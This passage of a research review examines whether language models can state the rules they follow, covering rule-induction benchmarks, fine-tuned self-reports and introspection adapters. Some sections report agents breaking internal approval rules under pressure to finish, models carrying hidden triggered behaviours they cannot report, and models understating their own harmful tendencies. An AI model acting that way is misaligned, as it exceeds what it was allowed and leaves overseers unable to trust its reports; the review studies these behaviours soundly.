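The gap also appears with numbers. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short lists of numbers that change according to a rule. For example, a rule might replace the first two numbers in a list of three with the sum of the last two and leave the last number unchanged, so that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. The model saw five examples and then had to either state the rule or transform a new list.

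With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated 41 percent of the rules and transformed 68 percent of the new lists correctly, while Claude 3.5 stated 44 percent and transformed 79 percent. With five numbers, Claude 3.5 stated 22 percent and transformed 65 percent. The reverse held for GPT-4 with lists of eight numbers, where it stated 46 percent of the rules but transformed 42 percent of the lists correctly. Li and colleagues found broadly similar gaps when they presented the same rules as stories about trading, as computer code and as changes to strings of letters.

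A prediction might be easier to guess than a rule. To test this, Li and colleagues corrupted one of three examples and measured how much accuracy fell. Corruption would have little effect on a model that was guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters both for stating rules and for predicting. Claude's fell by 81 percent for stating rules and 66 percent for predicting. Guessing therefore can't explain most of the gap between the two tasks, although this doesn't prove that they are equally hard.

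Li and colleagues propose that models often reason from nearby examples. If a model has seen 3, 3, 7 become 10, 10, 7, it can work out a likely answer for 3, 4, 7 by adjusting the earlier answer, without finding a rule for all lists. They tested this on lists of five numbers by varying how close the examples were to the new list. When every number in every example differed by at most one from the corresponding number in the new list, GPT-4o was right 84 percent of the time. It scored 66 percent with randomly chosen examples and 49 percent when every number differed by more than one.

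Similar examples should usually give less information about a general rule, because they cover fewer possibilities. Yet they greatly improved GPT-4o's predictions, which suggests that it was using their similarity to the new list. When GPT-4o answered one list correctly with nearby examples, it usually did well on similar lists but much worse on lists chosen from the whole range.

Li and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They gave models more and more examples and found that the models usually predicted a particular output correctly before they could state the rule. They take this as evidence that the models didn't use a rule, since a rule-based reasoner would need the rule first. But a rule-based reasoner could predict correctly while still undecided between several rules, if those rules give the same output for that input. Liu and colleagues calculated that, in their own setting,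 the examples determined the correct output before they determined the rule for 82 percent of the test inputs, so even a perfect reasoner would often predict correctly before it could state the rule.

Asking for the rule first can also make predictions worse. In one test on lists, GPT-4o was right 76 percent of the time when it answered directly, but only 56 percent of the time when it had to state a rule and apply it. A model that applies a wrong rule can miss an answer it would otherwise have gotten right.

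### Whether the model follows another rule that fits

A model that states the wrong rule may be accurately describing the rule it follows, if that rule also fits the demonstrations. For example, it might state "three-letter words" instead of "words containing T" and then list three-letter words. The tester has to compare the stated rule with the model's own answers to tell whether this has happened.

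*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* tests GPT-4 on both stating a hidden rule and applying it. Each rule determines which objects, such as a "medium blue rectangle", belong to a category with a made-up name. In 34 of the rules, only the object's own features matter, as in "circle or blue". In the other 78, the answer depends on the other objects shown, as in "the only blue object". After each set of labeled objects, GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label a new set. The researchers turned its stated rules into computer code to see which labels they produced.

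For the simpler rules, GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time. Its final stated rule was equivalent to the target for only 15 of the 34 rules, but it labeled 93.4 percent of the later objects correctly. The stated rule was often a good approximation. When the target was "blue or green", for example, the stated rule covered green objects and blue triangles or rectangles, which leaves out only blue circles, and it fitted 95 percent of the labels GPT-4 had been given.

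The model's final statements matched none of the 78 harder rules. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", it gave "small blue circle", which was right for 98 percent of the labels. In other cases it combined features of earlier examples into a rule that fitted badly. In the sample the researchers checked, its labels still agreed with its statements 95.5 percent of the time, but its accuracy on later objects was only 68.7 percent.

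The agreement may be high because GPT-4 wrote the rule and the labels in the same response, so it could read its own rule before it labeled the objects. Liu and colleagues asked for rules and predictions separately. GPT-4's accuracy on the simpler rules was 98.7 percent when it only labeled objects and 93.4 percent when it also stated a rule, so writing the rule may have changed how it labeled them. A rule stated this way can match the answers that follow it without matching the answers the model would have given if it had not stated a rule.

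The objection is weaker against Liu and colleagues' results. Their demonstrations nearly always fitted only one of the permitted rules, though a model could still have approximated that rule or compared items for similarity. But about a third of the correct predictions contradicted the rule the model stated, so the model did not use that rule to make them.

A correct output can also come from a rule that works but isn't the intended one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using a set of 480 puzzles called ConceptARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, then has to change a new grid in the same way. In the text version, numbers represent the colours. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave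 both a rule and a grid.

In one puzzle, where arbitrary numbers represented colours, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and took the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depended on which numbers were assigned to the colours, so it could fail on a different row.

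OpenAI's o3 got about 76 percent of the grids right, and people got 73 percent. But o3 stated an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27 percent of its correct grids, compared with about 7 percent for people. The models' grids matched the rules they stated in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. Like GPT-4, the models usually described the rule they had found well enough to account for their output, and their main problem was that it was sometimes the wrong rule.

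A single correct output may therefore be weak evidence of the rule behind it. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The strongest open-weight model tested got 63 percent of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. In most puzzles, a model that got one grid right got another wrong, which it shouldn't do if it had found the rule and could apply it reliably.

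### Whether the grading is too strict

A strict grader can create a gap between doing a task and stating its rule by rejecting statements that are nearly correct. GPT-4's description of "blue or green" gets 95 percent of the labels right, but it fails if it must be equivalent to the target rule. Across all stages of the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4's statements fitted 90.1 percent of the labels it had already seen, while 44.1 percent of its final statements were equivalent to the target.

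Liu and colleagues' exact score for attributes is strict, because one extra attribute counts as a complete failure. Applying the stated rule to new inputs is a more forgiving test, because a nearly correct rule would get most inputs right, whatever its wording. The models' rules scored close to 50 percent on this test too, so strict grading can't explain the result. The fixed answer format could express every target rule, though it might have prevented a model from expressing a vague but useful idea.

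ArticulateRules used GPT-4 to grade the fine-tuned model's explanations. Sherburn and colleagues accepted an unexpected rule if it described the model's behaviour on a wide range of ordinary and altered strings. They also checked that GPT-4 could grade competently. A few grading mistakes could hide an occasional success, but would hardly turn frequent success into zero correct answers out of 200.

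The comparison between o3 and people is less certain. Four graders separately classified 192 of the ConceptARC rules, and pairs of graders agreed on about 85 percent on average, which is reasonable for a judgement about which idea a rule expresses. However, for about 19 percent of the correct grids that people produced, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these rules had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7 to about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That assumption is extreme, but the size of the gap between o3 and people depends heavily on how the missing and unclear rules are counted.

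Contestants in the International Linguistics Olympiad have to figure out how an unfamiliar language works from a few examples. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors from the competition graded models' answers and explanations by the standard they usually apply to people. They found that models often gave an example sentence instead of stating a rule, and missed broad patterns that human contestants sometimes described correctly.

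### Evidence from newer models

The four models in Liu and colleagues' main experiment were released in 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at stating word rules. The results from 2026 suggest that the gap has not disappeared, but they come from different tasks and measure it slightly differently.

In the text game about warriors and guardians, Zheng and colleagues found that people who missed the rule generally played poorly. The correlation between stating the rule and playing well was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. Some models, most clearly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played fairly well but scored almost zero for their descriptions of the rule.

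This may be partly because they copied. A model can try a weapon that appears in the earlier accounts, which is likely to work when there are few weapons to choose from. Zheng and colleagues calculated how often this strategy would succeed and varied how many of the useful accounts the model saw. In one version of the game, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best with only some of the accounts and got worse as more were added. Their scores rose and fell with the success rate of copying. In several other versions, scores improved until the accounts were enough to identify the rule and then levelled off, as they should if the models were using the rule.

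The strongest model in these studies is GPT-6-Sol, which *RuleForge* (2026) tests on rules shown in images. On new combinations of rules, GPT-6-Sol chose the correct rule from a list 84.09 percent of the time but explained it correctly only 5.31 percent of the time. On another set of rules, the figures were 68.81 and 21.32 percent. Choosing from a list is in one respect easier than predicting an output, because the model only has to recognise the correct rule. The results therefore show that GPT-6-Sol can recognise many rules it doesn't state unaided, but they don't show that it could use those rules to produce new images or predict new cases.

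## Whether a model can state what it was trained to do

A model that gets its examples in the prompt can reread them before it states the rule, but a fine-tuned model saw its examples only during training and has to state the rule without them. Sherburn and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 never stated its word rules in 200 attempts, while other fine-tuned models have stated theirs, some in surprising detail. The results seem to depend on the kind of rule and on how the tester asks for it.

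The test also needs different controls. Without visible examples, a model can still guess the answer, so the tester has to know how often it would give the same answer without the training. Training may also teach something other than the target rule. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 trained on a simulated coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time learned to predict heads with a probability above 90 percent. If it answered "80 percent", it would describe the coin correctly but not its own predictions.

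### Functions and cities learned from scattered examples

The coin experiment comes from Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. In their main test of whether a model can state the rules it has learned, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x − 1 or the remainder after dividing by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name. A typical training document was a few lines of code that applied a named function to a number, followed by the output. No single document gave enough information to identify a function. None of the 96,000 training documents defined a function, though some combined two.

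Treutlein and colleagues then asked the model questions such as "What function does gtipfi compute?", had it answer in code, and ran the code to check its outputs. This avoids the problem of an executor that fills in the gaps in a vague definition, since a computer runs the code only as written. As a baseline, they measured how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about the other names. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would be right about 5 percent of the time.

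GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but had trouble with those that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time but never defined x + 5 correctly. For x + 5 it often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had identified the kind of function but not the constant. The researchers don't know why the model did so much better on x − 1 than on x + 5. In a separate experiment it could define x + 883, so unfamiliar numbers were not the obstacle.

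In another task, the documents gave distances between a place called, for example, "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Asked for the place's real name, GPT-3.5 gave the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also use what it had learned to pick a typical food of the place from five options, giving the right one a probability of 57 percent when the other four came from neighbouring countries. But Treutlein and colleagues used only five hidden cities, all of them famous, such as Paris and Tokyo, because a model trained on distances from Ankara tended to answer Istanbul.

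Having a name for the rule may also help a model state it. When the data came from two unnamed functions, the models did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given.

When the training documents were put in its prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it had after fine-tuning. However, the prompt held at most 200 documents, while the fine-tuned model had seen about 5,000 relevant to each question about a function. GPT-3.5 was also not allowed to reason before answering.

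### Trained tendencies and preferences

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, tested whether models can describe a tendency instead of a function. They fine-tuned models on consistently risky choices, such as taking a gamble over a guaranteed reward, without labelling them as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, note that the models could not have copied this description, because the training data contained only choices. But learning to choose risky options may also have taught the models to call themselves risk-seeking, without giving them any separate knowledge of how they choose.

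*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. The questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "How secure is the code you write?" The model trained to take risks described itself correctly in every answer, and one trained to write insecure code did so in 82 percent. In the third experiment, the model learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a particular word. It revealed its aim in 72 percent of answers when the word was "ring" and 68 percent when it was "spring".

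Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for untrained models, which would be right half the time if they guessed between "risk" and "safety", but they do report a rough substitute. When they applied the internal change learned from insecure code and asked about risk, only about 10 percent of answers counted as correct, and about 20 percent did in the reverse case. The questions alone therefore don't seem to produce the high scores.

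A model's description of itself can also change when further training changes its behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful and then on data that reversed the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round of fine-tuning than they did before it or after the second.

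Plunkett and colleagues made guessing almost useless by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. Each attribute i had a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth picked the option with the higher total

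w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide. The models saw 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

After training, the researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices and separately asked the model to report them. The correlation between the two was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reports from the untrained versions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that such reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. Either source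 would be acceptable in a test of understanding if the report matched the behaviour.

### A ban that the model could not list

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found almost the opposite. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. He trained one version with supervised learning on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients with substitutes, and another with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the fraction of the five ingredients absent from the model's recipe. The training prompts never mentioned a ban.

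He then asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes.

| Question | What the score counts | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? | Answers that leave out all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef use? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Average number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
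| You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Which ones? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both kinds of training taught the model to obey the ban, but the trained models scored lower than the untrained model at naming the banned ingredients. The untrained model had no ban to report, so its score of 0.48 shows how often a model names these ingredients without having been trained to avoid them.

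The answers to the question about chefs suggest why. The trained models often left the five ingredients out of the chef's list too, even though their training doesn't change what a chef uses. Agarwal concludes that they had learned to suppress the words in any context, not to avoid the ingredients in their own recipes. A model that has learned not to write "garlic" will have trouble writing that it avoids garlic. Reinforcement learning did more damage because its reward depended only on the absence of the five ingredients, while the supervised version also learned from the rest of each recipe.

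The score out of five makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. The third question covers only what a chef would put in that particular dish, and few dishes call for all five ingredients. A model that had learned the whole rule could answer correctly by naming only one or two. This lowers the highest possible score but doesn't explain why training reduced the score.

Agarwal also tried to teach the distinction directly, by rewarding a model for leaving the ingredients out of its own cooking and including them in a chef's. The two rewards conflicted, and the model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere. Only 3 percent of dishes left out all five. Yet the model named 0.76 of the ingredients as things it avoided, the highest score of any version, so without the compliance score it would have seemed to know its rule best.

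### How the question changes the result

Agarwal argues that the model still had access to the rule and failed only when it had to list what it avoided. His main evidence is that the model could predict its own recipes. When he asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient.

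He also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict which ingredients the model would leave out, using its internal activity just before it starts to write. The best probe scored 83.8 percent, lower than the model's own predictions. It clearly beat the base rate only for soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose use varies most between dishes. A recipe for Scandinavian salmon contains no soy sauce whether or not it is banned, so the probe may have detected the type of dish rather than the rule. The type of dish could also have helped the model make its own predictions.

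A bigger problem with the 87.8 percent is that the recipes used for this comparison don't seem to come from a model that obeyed the ban. In them, the model left out garlic only 19 percent of the time, but a model that leaves all five ingredients out of 90 percent of its dishes must leave garlic out of at least 90 percent. Agarwal doesn't say which version of the model wrote the recipes. Asking a model what it would use is also close to asking it to do the task. It can answer dish by dish without being able to say what its answers have in common.

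A version that also saw 20 questions and answers about the ban during training, with all five ingredients named in every answer, provides a better test of the wording. When the prompt mentioned that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, this model named at least one of them 43 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the ordinary supervised version. When asked what a chef would use that it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 banned ingredients per answer, so at most 16 percent of those answers named any. Whether the model seemed to know its rule therefore depended on the wording. But the prompt that mentions training also encourages guessing, as the untrained model's 65 percent shows.

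A larger study found the same problem with tendencies that models already have. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models on nine tests of behaviour, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked the models to predict how their behaviour would vary between situations. When asked directly, the models made predictions that had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.22 when the models had to say which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items.

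However, when the researchers showed the models the same items but asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28, so the improvement didn't come from self-knowledge. A better question can produce better predictions that aren't specific to the model. The models also answered the direct question with near-constant denials on some tests, and they reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

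Training may make models' predictions of their own behaviour more specific. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did. Blandfort and Pawar also improved some predictions by training models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to act.

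### Training a model to report on itself

If rewording the question isn't enough, a tester can change the model that answers it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on many fine-tuned models whose behaviours they know. They then attach it to a new model and ask the model about its behaviour. Qwen3 models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, described their trained behaviour less than 10 percent of the time without the adapter. The adapter raised the rate to 37.7 percent for the smallest model and 77.3 percent for the largest.

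Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that this adapter missed some behaviours entirely. It always detected a model that inserted French phrases but never one that switched to French. Their alternative, SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model:

1. They run the fine-tuned model on some of its training prompts and on an equal number of neutral prompts. The average difference in its internal activity gives a direction that represents the learned behaviour.
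2. They train the adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour. The replies begin with openings such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that", and the training pushes the model's activity towards that direction as it continues.
3. A further part of the training keeps the replies in ordinary English. Otherwise, the model may start writing in French instead of reporting that it switches to French.

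None of the questions mentions a particular behaviour, and a model without the adapter tends to answer them with stock claims about being a helpful assistant. The openings imply that there is something unusual to report, but they are not enough alone. When Kutsyk and Zieliński left out the push towards the learned behaviour, the correct reports largely disappeared.

Across seven hidden behaviours and one control, SAR had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the earlier adapter. A question counts as a hit if at least one of five answers describes the behaviour. If each answer were independently right 20 percent of the time, the hit rate would be

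1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 0.67.

The hit rate can therefore be high even when most answers are wrong, and someone who doesn't already know the behaviour can't tell which answers are right. In 29 percent of all its answers, SAR described a behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59 percent for the earlier adapter.

SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so it might just repeat that data. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it at several stages of one model's training. The hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly learned to switch to French and above 0.50 afterward, although the data stayed the same throughout.

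The reports still leave out the condition that triggers the behavior. The model switched to French only when a hidden marker appeared in the prompt. SAR could get it to report the switch but not the marker, and in some reports the model invented a condition, such as a greeting in Spanish. A user who relied on the statement "I answer in French" would be wrong about every prompt without the marker. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had a similar result with Gemma 3 12B. It learned almost perfectly to take risks only after a trigger, but when asked about the trigger it did worse than the untrained model.

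### What could explain the conflict

| Study | Model | What it had learned | What it had to state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | The function x − 1 | A definition | About 65% correct |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | A preference for risk | One word or a number | 100% correct |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o | Random preferences | Five weights | Correlation 0.54 (untrained 0.10) |
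| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Risk-taking after a trigger | Whether it had a trigger | Worse than untrained |
| Agarwal | Llama 3.1 8B | A ban on five ingredients | Ingredients it avoids | 0.16 or 0.07 of 5 (untrained 0.48) |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński | Qwen3 14B with an adapter | Mostly triggered behaviours | Anything unusual | Hit rate 0.66 |

Model size is probably not the main reason some models can state what they were trained to do better than others. Gemma 2 9B is barely larger than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it described its preference for risk every time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but Qwen3's unaided reports did not improve with size.

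The kind of rule probably matters more. "Risky" is a common word for a concept the model already had, and Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often just pushes a model towards such a concept, which can affect both its choices and its self-description. No single word covers garlic, butter, cream, soy sauce and sugar. Still, GPT-4o could report arbitrary weights, so a model can report a rule that doesn't match a familiar concept. In that test, the question supplied the character and the attributes and the model only had to fill in the numbers, whereas the recipe model had to recall the ingredients unprompted.

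The training method can also matter. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma could state a function when they fine-tuned a single layer, but hardly ever when they fine-tuned every layer.

The ingredient ban also differs from the other rules because stating it requires writing the words that training had suppressed. Nothing in the risk experiments discouraged the word "risky". This may be the most important difference, but no study has varied it separately from the others. A study could do so by asking the recipe model about one ingredient at a time, so that it could answer yes or no without writing a banned word. If it answered correctly, its poor lists would come from difficulty recalling or writing the words rather than from not knowing the rule.

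## What a correct statement says about carrying out the task

A model that describes a task badly causes a user little trouble if it does the task well. It causes more trouble if it states the task correctly and then does it badly, because the user may have taken the correct statement as a reason to let it start work. Whether that is a good reason depends on how often models succeed after stating a task correctly, and on how often they would have succeeded anyway.

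### Three figures for judging a check

Suppose a model states the rule for each of 100 tasks and then attempts them all, succeeding at 60. It states 70 of the rules correctly and succeeds at 56 of those tasks. It states the other 30 wrongly and succeeds at only four of them. Three figures describe how useful the statements were:

- Success given a correct statement is 56 out of 70, or 80 percent.
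- Failure given a wrong statement is 26 out of 30, or 87 percent.
- The gain over the base rate is 20 points, because the model succeeds at 60 percent of all the tasks but 80 percent of those it states correctly.

An equivalent formula for the gain shows what limits it:

gain = P(wrong statement) × [P(success | correct statement) − P(success | wrong statement)].

In the example, the gain is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.13), or about 20 percentage points. If the model had stated only three of the 100 rules wrongly and the two success rates had not changed, the gain would have been about two percentage points. The gain can never exceed the share of wrong statements.

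*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office jobs that they could finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document, such as a requirement for two signatures before a payment. When the software repeatedly prompted the models to finish, they broke the rule in 43.6 percent of runs. A judge model checked 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them (89 percent), the tested model had written down the rule before breaking it.

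The 89 percent is the share of rule-breakers that had stated the rule, which is different from the probability that a model will break a rule it has stated. Confusing the two is the inverse fallacy, which *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) describes as reading a likelihood as a posterior. To avoid it, a tester also has to count the models that wrote the rule down and then obeyed it. Suppose the 89 percent holds for all the violations. If every obedient model had also written the rule down, models that wrote it down would break it 41 percent of the time, slightly less than average. If only half of the obedient models had, the figure would be 58 percent. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because in a comparison sample of runs without the pressure to finish, 88 percent of the models that stopped short of a violation cited the rule or the missing approval as their reason.

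### Three rules for the same task

In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents which rule they were supposed to follow just before they began to follow it. An agent is a model that acts through software, here by clicking, typing or moving a robot's arms. The benchmark has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot.

Each task comes with three alternative rules for reaching the same goal from the same starting point. In one computer task, the agent rewrites three customers' notification drafts. The first rule requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, the second a capital followed by lowercase letters, and the third a capital at the start of every word. In one robot task, the agent loads four blocks into a box, and each rule sets a different colour order. An agent that acted out of habit could satisfy at most one of the three rules.

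The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person following it. The video never states the rule, so the agent has to infer it, as in instruction induction. A program then checks the final state of the files, messages or blocks. Liu, Li and colleagues built the applications and wrote the rules themselves, so that models could not have seen them in training. People completed every version of every task through the same interface, which shows that the tasks are possible.

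The main results use one of the three rules for each task. Each cell gives the success rate with the rule as text, then with the rule as video.

| Model | Computer tasks | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 / 81.8 | 26.0 / 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 / 77.3 | 24.0 / 28.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 / 29.1 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 / 14.5 | 12.0 / 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 / 28.2 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
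| Kimi K3 | 28.2 / 24.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

A model can succeed by copying the video. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6 percent of the time when the task matched the video exactly, but only 46.2 percent of the time when it involved new items, such as different songs to rename. The main results therefore use new items wherever the task allows. The two strongest models did not show this drop, and they did almost as well when the task moved to an application with a different layout.

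Further experiments used a subset of 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks. Without any rule, GPT-6 Astra completed 5.4 percent of these computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were coincidences. In a Minesweeper task, for example, one model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be the cell the rule required.

On the same subset, Liu, Li and colleagues tested agents on all three rules, showing a video each time, and added a multiple-choice question about the rule. They asked it between the video and the agent's first action, in a separate branch of the conversation. The agent doing the task never saw the answer, so answering could not affect its work, as it could have in the experiments where GPT-4 and o3 wrote a rule and an answer in the same response.

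GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3 percent of the questions about computer tasks and 98.0 percent of those about robot tasks. It succeeded in 57.7 percent of the computer runs and 19.6 percent of the robot runs.

### How little a correct answer added

The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Testing three rules on each of 37 computer tasks gives 111 runs, with 108 correct answers and 64 successes. The overall percentages do not show how many of the three wrong answers came before a success, so some cells contain a range.

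| GPT-6 Astra, computer tasks | Successful runs | Failed runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 61 to 64 | 44 to 47 | 108 |
| Wrong answer | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| All runs | 64 | 47 | 111 |

The success rate given a correct answer therefore lies between 56.5 and 59.3 percent. The base rate is 57.7 percent, so a correct answer raised the estimate by at most 1.6 points and may have lowered it. The 51 robot runs had 50 correct answers and 10 successes, so the success rate given a correct answer lies between 18 and 20 percent, compared with a base rate of 19.6 percent. GLM-5.3-Flash answered all 51 robot questions correctly and succeeded in 5.9 percent of the runs, so a correct answer did not change the estimate for that model.

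Runs in which a model succeeded after a wrong answer made up at most 6 percent of any model's total. This does not show that a wrong answer is a good warning of failure, because the percentage is of all runs, not just those with a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra gave only four wrong answers in 162 runs, so its share could not have exceeded 2.5 percent even if it had succeeded after every one.

GPT-6 Astra probably succeeded after at least two of its four wrong answers. Liu, Li and colleagues report that each model identified the rule and then failed in 53 to 69 percent of its runs. For GPT-6 Astra, 53 percent is 86 runs. It failed 88 times in all, so at most two failures followed a wrong answer. Four cases are far too few to show that a wrong answer is harmless, but they don't suggest that it predicted failure.

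When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the check excludes almost no runs, so the runs that will fail pass it too. The check can help more with weaker models. GLM-5.3-Flash failed 130 times and had identified the rule in at most 112 of those runs, so it must have answered wrongly before at least 18 failures, all on computer tasks.

Knowing the rule still matters a great deal. With the rule from the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra completed 75.7 percent of the 37 computer tasks after watching the video and 5.4 percent without it. If half of the agents had missed the video, and answers to the question identified them perfectly, the overall completion rate would be 40.5 percent, and a correct answer would raise the expected rate by 35 points. The same question about the same tasks would then be very informative, because its value depends on how common misunderstandings are among the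 agents that answer it.

The agent's result on the same task under another rule predicted its success much better than its answer to a question about the rule. GPT-6 Astra completed 18 of the 37 computer tasks under rule A, 18 under rule B, and 14 under all three rules. So of the 18 tasks it completed under rule A, it completed at least 14, or 78 percent, under rule B. That is at least 29 points above its overall rate of 49 percent under rule B, a large difference, though the sample is small. Some tasks were within the agent's ability and others were not, and the question about the rule did not measure this.

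In the medium and hard computer tasks, the question also covers only part of the work, because the rule governs one step of a longer job. About 27 percent of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs in the main experiment earned partial credit, for example by getting that step right but leaving the rest unfinished. A correct answer may predict success on that step better than success on the whole job.

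### Whether multiple choice makes the check too easy

An agent that does not know the rule can still guess the right option. If a share κ of agents know the rule and the rest guess among k options, the expected score is

κ + (1 − κ)/k.

Blind guessing inflates such a high score very little. With four options, a score of 97.3 percent would mean that about 96.4 percent knew the rule, and even with two options, 94.6 percent would have known it.

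Recognition could inflate the score much more. An agent might notice that the video involves capital letters without working out the pattern, then choose correctly from a list that includes "uppercase the first letter, lowercase the rest" by comparing each option with what it saw. GPT-6-Sol recognised many image rules that it could not explain, though those rules were of a different kind, so the same gap need not appear here. Still, 97.3 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often GPT-6 Astra could have stated the rule unaided.

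An open question would probably produce more wrong answers, but this would increase the gain only to the extent that the runs with wrong answers were also the ones that failed. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had stated the rule correctly in only 80 of its 111 computer runs. If all 64 successes were among those 80, the success rate given a correct statement would be 80 percent. If the wrong statements were unrelated to the failures, it would still be about 58 percent, the rate across all 111 runs.

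### Rules in a model's own words

In a study by Beger and colleagues, models received ConceptARC puzzles as either text or images and stated the rules freely. The study published the shares of intended, unintended and incorrect rules among correct and incorrect grids, so we can calculate how often a grid was right after each kind of rule.

| Model and format | All grids | After the intended rule | After an incorrect rule |
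|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 96% | 35% |
| o3, images | 29% | 51% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 77% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 19% | 2% |

Here, the chance of a correct grid was 14 to 35 percentage points higher when the model stated the intended rule. Wrong rules were common enough for this difference to appear, since o3 stated the intended rule for only 57 percent of the text puzzles and 40 percent of the image puzzles.

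The gain depends on what counts as correct. If a grader also accepts unintended rules that fit the examples, o3's success rate on text puzzles where its stated rule was accepted falls from 96 to 83 percent, and the gain shrinks from 20 points to 7. A user often has to grade this way, because someone with only the examples cannot always tell an unintended rule from the intended one.

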